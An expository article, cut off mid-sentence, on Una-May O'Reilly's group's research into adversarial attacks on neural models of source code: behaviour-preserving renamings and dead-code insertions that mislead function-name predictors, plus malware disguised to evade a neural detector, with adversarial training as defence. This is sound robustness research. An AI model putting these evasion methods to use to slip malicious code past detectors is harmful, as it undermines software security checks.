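# Una-May O'Reilly's work on the adversarial robustness of neural models of source code

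## Code models and the edits that mislead them

Una-May O'Reilly is a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In part of her research, she studies how a small edit to a computer program can make a neural network give a wrong answer about it, even though the program still runs exactly as before, and whether retraining makes the network harder to fool. She holds a doctorate from Carleton University in Ottawa, joined MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL) in 1996, and leads its ALFA (AnyScale Learning For All) group. In a 2022 interview, MIT CSAIL Alliances' *Una-May Podcast 2*, she named "adversarial intelligence" as a current focus of the group, by which she meant the way conflicts demand intelligence and escalate because of it. Before turning to source code, the group worked on malware detectors. In *Adversarial Deep Learning for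 Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (2018), Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues, including O'Reilly, disguised malicious Windows programs to evade a neural network, then trained the network to detect them.

### From a function's body to its name

A code model is a neural network trained to predict something about a program from its source text, such as whether it contains a bug or whether a variable holds a number or a string. In much of the research on fooling code models, the experimenter hides a function's name, gives the model the body, and compares the model's guess with the name the programmer chose. Alon, Levy and colleagues (2018) argue in *code2seq* that this task is a good benchmark because names in open-source Java projects tend to be succinct and precise, and because a function's body is often a complete logical unit. The task also needs no hand labelling, since programmers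 have already named their functions. The largest dataset in *code2seq* has about 16 million examples.

Before the model processes source code, software cuts it into tokens (keywords, operators, names) and splits compound names into subtokens, so that `ArrayList` becomes "array" and "list". The vocabulary is the list of all the pieces available to the model. In *STRATA*, the first preprint on one of the group's own attacks, Springer, Reinstadler and O'Reilly (2020) count 71,766 subtokens in the smallest of the three Java datasets that Alon and colleagues used. For each subtoken, the model stores an embedding, a vector of numbers that training adjusts until words with similar uses have similar vectors. The model also outputs a sequence of subtokens, about three for the average name. For `setMaxConnectionsPerServer`, it should produce "set max connections per server".

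O'Reilly's group attacked two architectures, seq2seq and code2seq. Seq2seq, short for sequence-to-sequence, comes from machine translation. Its encoder reads the program's tokens from left to right and turns them into vectors, and its decoder writes the name one subtoken at a time, giving the most weight at each step to the most relevant vectors. Code2seq keeps the decoder, but its encoder reads paths through the program's syntax tree. The tree's leaves are names and values, and its inner nodes are structures such as loops and declarations. Each path runs from one leaf to another, and the model samples up to 200 of them. Alon and colleagues illustrate the advantage with two functions that count how often a character occurs in a string, one using a `for` loop and the other a `do-while` loop. The two functions look quite different as text, but many of their paths are nearly identical.

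A model that reads the syntax tree can still depend heavily on names. *code2vec* (2018), which describes an earlier model that also reads syntax-tree paths, reports how the trained model scored when parts of its input were hidden. It scored 58.4 with everything visible (on the F1 scale explained below, here out of 100), 40.6 with names and other leaf values but no paths, and 12.3 with paths alone. The model had learned to expect names, so the last figure probably exaggerates what a model trained without them would lose. The dependence still matters, because anyone can change the names in a program without changing what it does.

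### Scoring a guess

The appendix to Springer and colleagues' paper gives the example of a short Java function called `computeProduct`. It sets a variable named `product` to 1, multiplies it by each integer in a list, and returns the result.

With the name hidden, code2seq predicted `product`. That is neither right nor quite wrong, and the F1 score exists to give partial credit in such cases. *An empirical study on Java method name suggestion* (2022) writes out its two ingredients. Precision is the share of predicted tokens that occur in the true name, and recall is the share of the true name's tokens that the model predicted. F1 is their harmonic mean:

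$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The one predicted token is correct, so precision is 1. The true name has two tokens and the model predicted one of them, so recall is 0.5 and F1 is 1/1.5, or about 0.67. Papers often multiply these scores by 100. Word order does not count, so *code2vec* treats `linesCount` as an exact match for `countLines`. If the model predicted `countBlankLines` for the same function, recall would be 1, precision two thirds, and F1 0.8.

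In experiments by Alon and colleagues, code2seq scored 59.2 on this measure on the largest Java dataset, compared with 55.2 for a seq2seq-style model. On the smallest dataset, the scores were 43.0 and 35.2. Even the better model was therefore far from reliable without an attack.

### Adversarial examples, in images and in code

The idea of attacking a model through tiny changes to its input became popular in image recognition. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes an adversarial example as an input that is almost indistinguishable from natural data but that the network classifies incorrectly. Finding one uses the same calculus as training. A network's loss is a number that grows as its answer gets worse. Training computes how the loss changes with each of the network's weights and adjusts the weights to lower it. An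 attacker holds the weights fixed, computes how the loss changes with each pixel, and adjusts the pixels to raise it. Because a pixel's brightness can change very slightly, thousands of changes too small to see can together produce a wrong answer.

Names in a program are discrete, so an attacker cannot change one by a small amount, as they could a pixel's value. Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2020), in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, point out that a model looks up each name by its position in a list. The derivative of the loss with respect to that position is zero almost everywhere, so it gives the attacker no direction in which to change the name. The edited program must also still parse, compile and compute the same thing. Changing a few characters will often stop a program from running, whereas an image with a few altered pixels still shows the same object.

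Attackers get around the second difficulty by using only edits that are safe by construction. Srikant, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Adversarial Computer Programs using Optimized Obfuscations*, the study in which O'Reilly's group optimised such edits, borrow them from program obfuscation, an old practice of making code hard to read so that rivals cannot reverse-engineer it. Changing `int sum = 0` to `int xyz = 0`, and renaming every later use of the variable to match, makes no difference to the computer and hides the variable's purpose from a reader. Some obfuscations replace what is there, as this one does. Others insert something inert, such as a statement that prints an arbitrary word. (Printing does add a line of output, so "inert" needs a slightly generous reading.)

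Srikant and colleagues call such changes "imperceivable" to both people and compilers so long as there are few of them. That is hard to accept as stated. Yefet and colleagues say that every change in code is perceptible, so they limit themselves to one. The analogy with images holds for the program's behaviour, which stays the same, but much less well for its appearance.

Springer and colleagues made one edit to the multiplication function, renaming the variable `product` to `identify` throughout. The function still multiplies integers, but code2seq now predicted `getIdentify`, and its F1 on this example fell from 0.67 to zero. They had chosen the word in advance to test whether they could make it appear in the model's prediction. The only token that code2seq had originally predicted correctly was also a variable name in the function body, which suggests that the original prediction came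 from that name.

### Training against an attacker

The standard defence is adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked examples generated against itself. Mądry and colleagues write it as one nested problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\,\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for an input and y for its correct answer, both drawn from the data D. L is the loss, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make. The attacker solves the inner maximization, finding the change δ in S that makes the loss as large as possible while the weights are fixed. The trainer solves the outer minimization, choosing weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average over the data. In practice the two steps alternate. The trainer attacks a batch of examples using the current model, updates the weights on the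 results, and then attacks the next batch using the updated model.

If the inner search were perfect, a loss close to zero would guarantee that no permitted change δ could fool the model. Real searches are approximate, and for all but small networks nobody can check every δ. A model trained against a weak attacker may have learned to resist only weak attacks, so much of the later argument about code models depends on how good the inner search is.

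O'Reilly's group had already encountered this problem in the malware study. Al-Dujaili and colleagues described each Windows file by 22,761 yes-or-no features, one for every system function that a file in their collection called. Their attacks could switch features on but never off, since removing a call might break the malicious payload. An ordinarily trained detector missed 8.1% of unaltered malware, but 99.7% after three of the group's four attacks and 41.7% after the other. The best retrained detector missed no more than 7.0% under any of the four, though its false alarms on harmless files rose from 8.2% to 11.8%. Its robustness carried over only partly to an attack by Grosse and colleagues, which pursues a different objective and caused it to miss 35.0%.

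### What other groups had found by 2020

Yefet and colleagues, at the Technion in Israel, found a way to use gradients on names. They represent a variable's name as a long vector with one entry per word in the vocabulary, all zeros except for a 1 at the word in use. The loss has a derivative with respect to this vector, which gives one number per candidate name, an estimate of how much switching to that name would change the loss. The attack renames the variable to the most promising candidate, runs the model, and repeats if the prediction has not changed. In their opening example, code2vec recognises a sorting function with 98.54% confidence. After the attack renames `array` to `ttypes`, the model predicts `contains` with 99.97% confidence.

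Renaming a single variable changed 94% of the predictions that code2vec had got right. Randomly chosen names changed about 66% with the same number of tries, so much of the weakness could be found without gradients. Two graph neural networks, which read a program as a network of linked nodes, were much more robust, with the attack succeeding on 42% of correct predictions for one and 16% for the other. However, those models had an easier task, choosing a variable from at most five candidates, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the architecture.

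The same paper reports tests of several defences on code2vec. Adversarial training cut the success rate of the renaming attack from 94% to about 31%, but lowered F1 on unattacked programs by five points (measured only on programs that the original model had right). Hiding every variable name, in both training and use, stopped the attack completely but lowered F1 by nearly ten points. Variable names therefore carried useful information for function naming.

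In *Adversarial Robustness for Code*, Bielik and Vechev (2020) of ETH Zürich studied type prediction for JavaScript and TypeScript and found that adversarial training alone raised robustness by only 0.2 to 7 percentage points, depending on the model. They attributed this to the input, since a model that reads the whole program gives an attacker hundreds of lines in which to interfere with any one prediction. They therefore reduced the input to the parts relevant to each prediction and let the model abstain when unsure. They measured robustness as the share of cases in which no edit they tried produced a wrong answer, counting abstentions as successes. For one graph network, robustness rose from 52.1% to 67.0%, with accuracy at 87.7%. A stricter version reached 99.9% accuracy and robustness on 29% of the cases and abstained on most of the rest. This might suit a tool whose users can do without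 an answer, but the method transfers less easily to function naming, where the whole function body may be relevant.

The work closest to what O'Reilly's group did next came from the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, gave their attacker eight kinds of edit:

- renaming a local variable, a parameter or a field
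- inserting a print statement or a block of code that never runs
- wrapping the function in an error handler
- replacing `true` or `false` with an equivalent expression
- unrolling one step of a loop

All but the last of these edits leave a hole for a word, which the attack fills using a gradient method adapted from Yefet and colleagues. The adversarial training keeps Mądry and colleagues' formula but replaces the perturbed input x + δ, which has no meaning for a program, with the program after a sequence of k edits.

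With one edit allowed, the attack tries all eight kinds and keeps the most damaging. On the small Java dataset, this lowered seq2seq's F1 from 37.8 to 23.3 and code2seq's from 41.4 to 24.6. After adversarial training, the two models scored 32.0 and 31.6 under attack, and both did slightly better than before on unmodified programs. Insertions caused most of the drop. Wrapping the function in an error handler lowered seq2seq's score by 9.4 points, while renaming a local variable lowered it by 2.2. The Technion result, where one renaming was nearly always enough to mislead the model, isn't directly comparable, because Yefet and colleagues searched over several candidate names, attacked a different model, and counted only predictions that had been exactly right before the attack.

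Training against single edits also helped against five at once. On another Java dataset, five edits lowered the ordinary seq2seq model's score from 32.3 to 9.8, but lowered the retrained model's score only from 37.8 to 29.7. In all of these experiments, Ramakrishnan and colleagues used the gradient only to choose the words in the edits. They chose at random which of a function's variables to rename and whether to put a print statement at the beginning or the end.

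## The 2021 paper: choosing where to edit and what to write

In a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2021, Srikant and colleagues took Ramakrishnan and colleagues' attack as their baseline and used gradients to choose where to edit a program as well as what to write. They call each place where the attacker can make an allowed edit a site, and they split the attack into two problems, choosing which sites to edit and choosing which word to write at each. In *Understanding Computer Programs*, the slides for his doctoral defence at MIT, Srikant (2023) phrases these as "Where to modify?" and "What to modify to?"

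### The formulation

The paper's example is a function called `foo` with two lines, `b = 0` and `r = b + 5`. It has five sites. The attacker can rename either variable or insert a print statement at any of three points, labelled I1 to I3 (before, between and after the two lines). Without the hidden name and the punctuation, but with the three insertion points, `foo` has twelve positions:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
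|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | def | I1 | b | = | 0 | I2 | r | = | b | + | 5 | I3 |
| z | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| New word | | | world | | | | | | world | | | set |

The vector z has a 1 wherever the attacker makes a change. Here the attacker renames `b` to `world` and adds `print("set")` at the end, and the model's prediction changes from `foo` to `delete`. For each position i, a second vector u_i records the word to write there, in the format that Yefet and colleagues used for names, with a single 1 at the chosen word. If P is the original program, with each token in the same format, the edited program is

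$$P' = (1-z)\cdot P + z\cdot u, \qquad \sum_i z_i \le k, \quad \sum_j u_{ij} = 1, \quad z_i,\, u_{ij} \in \{0,1\}$$

The new word replaces the original token where z is 1, and the original stays where z is 0. The perturbation strength k is the largest number of sites the attacker may edit. Taken literally, the formula counts three changes in the table, although the attacker edited two sites. A variable has to count as one site however often it occurs, because otherwise k = 1 would rule out renaming any variable that appears more than once.

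The attacker can use six of the eight kinds of edit from Ramakrishnan and colleagues: the three kinds of renaming, replacing `true` or `false`, inserting a print statement and inserting a block of dead code. Renaming an object's field assumes that the attacker can also change the class that defines the field.

Srikant and colleagues left out the other two, loop unrolling and the error handler, because they resembled the insertions already on the list and had a "negligible effect". The error handler's negligible effect is surprising, since it had lowered seq2seq's F1 by 9.4 points in Ramakrishnan and colleagues' Java experiments. Perhaps it adds little when the attacker can already insert print statements and dead code.

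The attacker looks for the z and u that minimise an "attack loss". Srikant and colleagues describe this as the cross-entropy of the model's output on the edited program. Cross-entropy is the usual training loss, and it is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability, so minimising it would help the model. The attack loss must be its negative:

$$\ell_{\text{attack}}(z,u) = -L(\theta,\, P',\, y)$$

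Lowering the attack loss then raises the model's error, as in Mądry and colleagues' inner maximization. *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) does include the minus sign. It chooses which links of a network to add or delete by much the same method as the 2021 paper, and Sijia Liu co-wrote both.

### From yes-or-no choices to gradients

With five sites, two edits and a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 25 billion combinations, which is too many to try. Gradients could guide the search if the entries of z and u were not restricted to 0 and 1.

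The solver therefore begins by letting every entry take any value from 0 to 1. The new word for `b` might be 0.7 of `world` and 0.3 of `hello`. No real program could contain such a blend, but the network can process it. Multiplying u by the table of embeddings gives a weighted average of the two words' vectors.

The attacker then uses projected gradient descent, the method that Mądry and colleagues used on images. The attacker computes how the attack loss changes with each entry of z and u, and moves every entry a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. This step often breaks the constraints, so the attacker then projects the result, which means replacing it with the nearest point that satisfies them. No constraint involves both z and u, so the attacker can project z and each u_i separately.

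If k = 1 and a step leaves z at (0.9, 0.8, 0.4) for three sites, the entries sum to 2.1, which is 1.1 over the budget. Subtracting about 0.37 from each gives (0.53, 0.43, 0.03), which sums to 1 apart from rounding. If the weights on three candidate words are (0.7, 0.6, 0.1), they sum to 1.4, which is 0.4 too high. Subtracting a third of that from each would make the last weight negative, so the nearest valid point sets it to 0 and subtracts 0.15 from the other two, giving (0.55, 0.45, 0).

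The two rules differ when the sum is too small. The budget for z is only an upper limit, so z = (0.3, 0.2, 0.1) can stay as it is. The word weights must sum to exactly 1, so the same numbers in u would rise to about (0.43, 0.33, 0.23). In general,

$$z^{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} \operatorname{clip}(z) & \text{if } \sum_i \operatorname{clip}(z_i) \le k \\ \operatorname{clip}(z-\tau) & \text{otherwise, with } \tau>0 \text{ such that } \sum_i \operatorname{clip}(z_i-\tau) = k \end{cases}$$

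$$u_i^{\text{new}} = \max(0,\; u_i-\lambda), \quad \text{with } \lambda \text{ such that } \sum_j u_{ij}^{\text{new}} = 1$$

Here "clip" sets negative entries to 0 and entries above 1 to 1. The solver finds τ and λ by bisection, repeatedly halving the interval that contains the answer. With the starting interval that Xu and colleagues recommend, eleven halvings would locate τ in the first example to within 0.001.

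Proposition 1 in the paper's appendix swaps the labels of these two solutions, so that z must sum to 1 and each u_i to at most k. This looks like a slip, because the constraints just above the proposition and the start of the proof are correct. Xu and colleagues, whom the proof cites, also derive the budgeted form for a variable that plays the role of z. Anyone who programmed the printed version would still get a different attack. At k = 5, the entries of z would sum to 1, so the attack would select one site on average.

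To turn the result of the descent into a real program, Srikant and colleagues treat the final values as probabilities and draw each choice at random. With z at (0.53, 0.43, 0.03), about half of the draws would select exactly one site, a quarter would select none, and a quarter would exceed the budget of one. To handle this, Xu and colleagues draw several times and keep the draw with the lowest attack loss among those within the budget.

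### Two ways to search, and smoothing

Srikant and colleagues tried two versions of the descent. Joint optimisation (JO) updates z and u in the same step. Alternating optimisation (AO) first improves z with u fixed, then u with the new z fixed. The two sets of choices depend on each other because the formula multiplies z by u. A site looks promising only if the word currently planned for it does damage, and the choice of word matters only at sites the attacker is likely to edit. JO tended to settle on poor solutions and needed about ten rounds. AO needed only three, and at k = 5 on the Python programs it produced a better attack. Each AO round takes about twice as much computation, but AO still uses less in total.

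Both versions had trouble with the shape of the loss, which changed abruptly between nearby points. On such a surface the gradient at one point may reflect a small local bump and give little idea of the wider slope. Randomised smoothing (RS) replaces the loss at a point with its average over slightly shifted copies of that point. In principle the attacker adds noise to both z and u. Srikant and colleagues found that smoothing u helped most and, to save time, added noise only there:

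$$\ell_{\text{smooth}}(z,u) \approx \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} \ell_{\text{attack}}(z,\; u+0.01\,\tau_j)$$

Each τ_j (not the τ of the projection) is a random vector of length at most 1, so the noise is small. Each average uses ten samples.

In one of the paper's examples, the model correctly predicts the name of a Python method, `call`. The method takes a parameter `a` and loops over pairs of `key` and `value`. Three attacks each make a single renaming, which does not change what the method does. The baseline attack picks a site at random, here the variable `key`, and renames it `save`, but the prediction stays the same. The group's attack without smoothing renames the parameter `a` to `copies`, also without effect. With smoothing, it picks the same parameter but renames it `datetime`, and the model predicts `create` instead.

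### How often the attack succeeded

The experiments used a seq2seq model whose ordinary F1 on the Python data was only about 34. Srikant and colleagues attacked only functions whose whole name it had predicted correctly, 2,800 in Python and 2,300 in Java, so that any error after an edit was due to the edit. Their main measure is the attack success rate (ASR):

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{name tokens predicted wrongly after the edit}}{\text{name tokens predicted correctly before it}}$$

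If the model had correctly answered "set item" and the edit changed its answer to "get item", one of the two tokens would be wrong and the ASR for that function would be 50%. The results, in per cent, were as follows.

| Attack | Python, k = 1 | Python, k = 5 | Java, k = 1 | Java, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (random sites, optimised words) | 19.87 | 37.50 | 22.93 | 33.16 |
| JO | 23.32 | 41.95 | 23.26 | 33.65 |
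| AO | 23.16 | 43.53 | 25.95 | 33.41 |
| JO+RS | 23.95 | 48.70 | 26.71 | 38.30 |
| AO+RS | 30.25 | 51.68 | 29.08 | 40.53 |

AO with smoothing was the strongest attack in every column. With five edits, it made the model wrong on about half of the Python tokens, and F1 on these functions fell from 100 to 47.92, compared with 59.54 under the baseline. Further edits raised the ASR only to about 60% at k = 20. Choosing both the site and the word at random had no measurable effect.

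The abstract reports a 52% improvement over the baseline, which is the relative gain for Python at k = 1, where the ASR rose by 10.38 points from 19.87. The relative gain for Python at k = 5 was 38%, and for Java it was 27% at k = 1 and 22% at k = 5. The introduction mentions a 1.5-fold increase on "large datasets of Python and Java programs", but only the Python result at k = 1 reaches that.

In his defence slides, Srikant described the k = 1 result as a model that "misunderstood 30% of programs" after a change to one variable name. But the 30% is a share of tokens, and the single edit could be any of the six kinds. The share of functions with at least one wrong token could be higher or lower, depending on how the errors were spread across functions.

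### What drives the gain

The paper concludes that the best attack optimises both the sites and the words. The table gives only partial support for this.

Comparing AO with the baseline comes close to isolating the choice of sites, since Srikant and colleagues used the baseline's own algorithm to choose the words. Optimising the sites added 3.3 points in Python at k = 1 and 6.0 at k = 5. In Java it added 3.0 at k = 1 and 0.25 at k = 5. If the Java names averaged three tokens each, 0.25 points would be about 17 tokens out of 6,900, and the table gives no margin of error. Five random edits may already cover most of the useful sites in a short function, but that would not explain why the gain in Python was larger at k = 5.

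Smoothing contributed more than site selection in all four columns, though only slightly more in Java at k = 1. On top of AO it added 7.1 and 8.2 points in Python, and 3.1 and 7.1 in Java. It acts on the choice of words, which the baseline also optimises, so in principle an attacker could smooth the baseline and leave its sites random. Srikant and colleagues did not report that combination, so it is unclear how much of the 52% depends on choosing sites well. Smoothing also requires ten evaluations of the loss where the plain attack needs one, but the extra computation alone is unlikely to explain the gain, because the baseline did not improve when it ran for more rounds.

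*CLAWSAT*, a later method from some of the same researchers for training more robust code models, optimises the words in its edits but chooses the sites at random (Jia, Srikant and colleagues, including Liu and O'Reilly, 2022). Random sites are simpler to implement and need less computation when training requires a new attack on every batch, so the choice is only weak evidence of which attack is stronger. It does suggest that the researchers did not consider optimised sites essential.

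The evidence for optimising sites is better outside code. *TextGrad* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022), which Liu also co-wrote, applied the same z and u to English sentences. Because a new word can change what a sentence means, it allowed only substitutes that a language model proposed for each position. Its attack succeeded on 93.5% of examples against one sentiment classifier, compared with 87.8% for a greedy search that used the same substitutes and replaced words in order of their effect on the prediction. This comparison doesn't isolate site selection either, but it shows that the joint formulation can beat a reasonable way of choosing sites, not just a random one.

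### Does the model merely lean on names?

The attacks cannot work only by removing variable names that the model has learned to copy into function names. Srikant and colleagues tested this by replacing all variable and parameter names in the training data with placeholders and training a new model. Its ordinary F1 was 30.90, not far below the original 33.74. AO+RS still had an ASR of 31.43% at k = 1 and 48.54% at k = 5, almost as high as before.

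The paper describes two versions of this test, one that hides the names only during training and another that also hides them when the model is tested. The table has only one row for masked names, and the fourth row mentioned in the text is missing. The printed row is probably the version with masking only in training, because its ASR figures at k = 1 are slightly higher than the original model's, while the text reports a lower ASR at k = 1 for the other version. If so, the model was trained without any real variable names, and they may have confused it unusually easily in the test. The missing row would have been stronger evidence, because an attack that still worked with every name hidden would have to rely on other edits, such as print statements and dead code. According to the text, the ASR in that version was "largely unchanged" at k = 5.

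The results against the masked model are another reason to doubt the value of choosing sites. At k = 5, AO without smoothing scored 37.53% and the baseline scored 37.21%.

Srikant and colleagues also repeated the attacks without print statements, because the added output could change the correct name. They concluded that leaving the statements out made no difference. That is true at k = 5, where the ASR of AO+RS fell by less than half a point, but at k = 1 it fell from 30.25% to 26.46%.

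### One model, one task

All of these results come from a single architecture. Srikant and colleagues postponed a test on code2seq because their software used a different programming framework. They expected the attack to work on it too, since code2seq also reads tokens. That is plausible because Ramakrishnan and colleagues' weaker attack had damaged both models about equally, but the new attack's advantage over the baseline could well be larger or smaller on code2seq.

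The task is also narrower than the uses that motivate the paper. The introduction describes an attacker who disguises malicious code as harmless, or hides open-source code in a company's proprietary software, but the experiments test neither. A wrong function name is easy to score and does little harm. A malware detector has a different output and different training data, so these success rates can't be assumed to apply to it.

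Finally, the attacker needs the model's weights, because the attack uses the model's gradients at every step. Someone who can only send programs to a company's model and read the answers cannot run this attack on it directly.

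## A simpler attack, and retraining as a defence

O'Reilly's group had also built STRATA (Simple TRAined Token Attack), which renames one local variable in a function and can work without the model's weights. The attacker can choose the new name using only word counts from a collection of Java code. Springer and colleagues tested it on code2seq, and also used it to check whether a model that had learned to resist one attack could resist another.

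### Why well-trained words mislead code2seq

Code2seq begins training with a random vector for every subtoken and adjusts a vector only when its subtoken appears in a training example. In the largest Java dataset, some subtokens appear more than 100 million times and others fewer than 150. Springer and colleagues compared the vectors before and after training and found that 90% had moved by less than 0.05. The rest, which belonged to more frequent subtokens, had moved much further and become noticeably longer, presumably because many small adjustments in a useful direction add up.

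Vector length matters because code2seq represents a name by adding the vectors of its first five subtokens, so a longer vector affects the sum more. A rare subtoken's vector is still close to its random starting value, and the rest of the network has had few chances to learn a response to it.

The very commonest subtokens, such as `get`, `set` and `string`, are an exception. Their vectors are short, and Springer and colleagues suggest that these words appear too often to help tell one function from another. There is a parallel in English. Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira (2022), in *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain*, measured how much a word w reveals about the words near it:

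$$\mathrm{KL}(w)=\sum_{w'} p(w'\mid w)\,\log\frac{p(w'\mid w)}{p(w')}$$

Here p(w′) is the overall frequency of the word w′, and p(w′ | w) is its frequency near w. Almost any word can appear near "the", which scores 0.04, while some specialised words score above 10. The squared length of a word's vector rose almost in proportion to this score. The parallel holds only for very common words, because rare words had the highest scores in the English data, whereas code2seq leaves the vectors of most rare words close to their starting values.

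STRATA attacks a function by picking one of its local variables at random and renaming it with subtokens drawn at random from a shortlist. For the model trained on the smallest dataset, the shortlist is either the 1,000 subtokens with the longest vectors, which requires access to the embeddings, or the 1,800 most frequent, which requires only subtoken counts. The new name can be a single subtoken, five subtokens joined together, or one subtoken repeated five times. Five copies of a vector add up to a vector five times as long, while five vectors of that same length pointing in unrelated directions add up to one only about 2.2 times as long.

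A single ordinary word can change a model's prediction. In one of the paper's examples, code2seq correctly predicts the name `sum` for a function that adds up a list, but predicts `getInt` when the variable `total` is renamed `answer`.

### How well it works

Springer and colleagues tested the attack on about 40,000 functions that contain a local variable, using three code2seq models trained on the small, medium and large Java datasets. The table gives F1, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the new name is one word (×1) or the same word repeated five times (×5).

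| Model | No attack | Any word ×1 | Any word ×5 | Long vector ×1 | Long vector ×5 | Frequent word ×1 | Frequent word ×5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.369 | 0.381 | 0.310 | 0.362 | 0.214 | 0.372 | 0.231 |
| Medium | 0.564 | 0.548 | 0.492 | 0.513 | 0.375 | 0.513 | 0.345 |
| Large | 0.608 | 0.536 | 0.488 | 0.542 | 0.360 | 0.548 | 0.388 |

On the small model, the attack lowers F1 from 0.369 to 0.214 with access to the embeddings and to 0.231 with word counts alone, so access to the embeddings helps the attacker only a little. On the medium model, word counts even seem to work better, but the appendix gives nearly the opposite scores (0.349 for long vectors and 0.377 for frequent words), so it is unclear which method is stronger there. Springer and colleagues chose the length of each shortlist that gave the lowest F1 on test functions from the small dataset, which probably makes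 the attack look slightly stronger than it is.

The attacker does not need the model's own training data either. With word counts from the large dataset, F1 on the small model fell to 0.279. With counts from the small dataset, F1 on the large model fell to 0.397, almost as low as with counts from its own dataset. The attack is also fast. After less than five minutes of preparation, an ordinary 24-core machine produced 20,000 attacked programs within seconds, while Ramakrishnan and colleagues' gradient method took several hours.

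The strongest version of the attack, which repeats a word five times, is also the least realistic. Springer and colleagues concede that it changes the meaning more than their other two options, and any programmer would notice a variable called `answerAnswerAnswerAnswerAnswer`. With a single word, the attack hardly works on the small model. On the large model, a single word lowers F1, but a random word lowers it just as much as one from either shortlist, so the drop probably comes from losing the original name, whatever replaces it.

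Springer and colleagues also tried a BiLSTM, a network that reads the program as a sequence of tokens. Its frequent words had long vectors too, but renaming variables to them did no more damage than renaming to random words. The advantage of well-trained words may therefore depend on the way code2seq adds subtoken vectors together. Springer and colleagues suspected this, but wrote that they had "not yet uncovered the whole story".

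### Do random edits matter?

The two attack papers report conflicting results for random edits. In the ICLR paper, choosing both the site and the word at random had an attack success rate of 0.00% in both Python and Java, whether with one edit or five. In STRATA, random words lowered F1 in eight of the nine combinations of model and naming style.

Several differences in the set-up might explain this. STRATA always renames a variable, while a random edit in the ICLR paper may only add a print statement or dead code. STRATA's largest effects come from five-word names, while the ICLR attack writes only one word at each place. The models also differ, since seq2seq does not add subtokens together as code2seq does. Srikant and colleagues tested only functions whose full names the model had predicted correctly. These were likely easy cases in which the model was confident, whereas Springer and colleagues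 included functions where a small change could alter the prediction.

These differences could easily make the effect smaller, but they seem less likely to make it exactly zero over thousands of predicted tokens, especially since random names changed most of code2vec's correct predictions in Yefet and colleagues' tests. The zero may come from how the random edits were implemented, and it is weak evidence that code models are robust to such edits.

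### Retraining against a stronger attack

Srikant and colleagues also used their attacks for adversarial training, retraining the seq2seq model once against the baseline attack and once against AO+RS, their strongest. They then attacked each model at k = 1. The figures are attack success rates in per cent, so lower is better for the model.

| Training | Baseline attack | AO | AO+RS |
|---|---|---|---|
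| Ordinary | 19.87 | 23.16 | 30.25 |
| Against the baseline | 17.99 | 18.87 | 19.11 |
| Against AO+RS | 12.73 | 13.01 | 13.75 |

The model trained against AO+RS was more robust than the model trained against the baseline attack. This was true under all three attacks, including the baseline itself, as expected from a better inner search.

The middle row is odd, however, because training against the baseline hardly reduced the baseline's own success but cut that of AO+RS by more than a third. After either kind of retraining, the success rates of the three attacks are within about a point of each other. Retraining seems to have removed the weaknesses that only a careful search could find, but not others that even an attack picking sites at random can exploit.

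All three attacks use the same kinds of edit and the same sort of gradient, so the table gives little evidence about attackers who use other methods. It also covers only one edit at a time, although the paper's own attacks did much more damage with five edits.

Srikant and colleagues also report no score for the retrained models on unmodified programs. The attack success rate counts only tokens that the model predicted correctly before the edit, so a model could lower its rate by getting fewer difficult functions right. Later results make a large loss of accuracy on unmodified programs unlikely. When Jia and colleagues trained a similar model against the baseline attack, its F1 on unmodified Python programs fell only from 33.33 to 33.03 (out of 100), while its F1 under attack rose from 26.16 to 32.20.

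### Resistance that does not carry over

Springer and colleagues used a simpler method to retrain the small code2seq model. They made fifteen attacked versions of every training example, five for each style of name, and trained the existing model on them for one more epoch (a full pass through the data). F1 under the strongest STRATA attack rose from 0.214 to 0.366, almost the model's original score, and F1 on clean programs went from 0.369 to 0.371.

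This test is easier than it looks, because the attacked examples came from the original model's embeddings and stayed fixed while the model changed. The retrained model may have learned only to ignore a variable whose name repeats one word five times. Springer and colleagues did not report how the retrained model performed against a gradient-based attack.

They did run the test in the other direction. They took a code2seq model that had undergone Ramakrishnan and colleagues' adversarial training and compared it with an ordinary one:

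| Model | No attack | Gradient-based attack | STRATA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.363 | 0.243 | 0.212 |
| Trained against gradient-based attacks | 0.367 | 0.342 | 0.240 |

Retraining restored most of the F1 lost to the gradient-based attack, but little of the F1 lost to STRATA. Testing the retrained model only with the attack used in training would have made it look nearly safe, even though STRATA, which needs less computation, could still reduce its F1 by a third.

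This result may mean that the gradient search is poor at finding harmful names, in which case a better search during training would help. Or the fivefold names may lie outside the set of changes that the training allowed, in which case even a perfect search would never have produced them and the trainer would have to widen the set. Testing the retrained model against single-word names would help show which explanation is right, but the published comparison gives only one STRATA score per model. The ordinary model's score of 0.212 is close to the fivefold result, so the comparison probably uses fivefold names. Nobody in the three studies used STRATA to test a model trained against AO+RS.

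### CLAWSAT: robustness from pre-training onwards

Jia and colleagues presented CLAWSAT in 2023 at SANER, a software engineering conference. It applies attacks during both pre-training, when a model learns general features of code from unlabelled programs, and fine-tuning, when it learns a particular task from labelled examples.

The pre-training stage is contrastive. The model turns each program into a vector, and learns to give two versions of the same program similar vectors and different programs dissimilar ones. ContraCode, an earlier method by Jain and colleagues, makes the second version with random edits that preserve the program's behaviour. CLAWSAT adds a third version, which an attacker edits so that its vector ends up as far as possible from the original's. In simplified notation, the model solves

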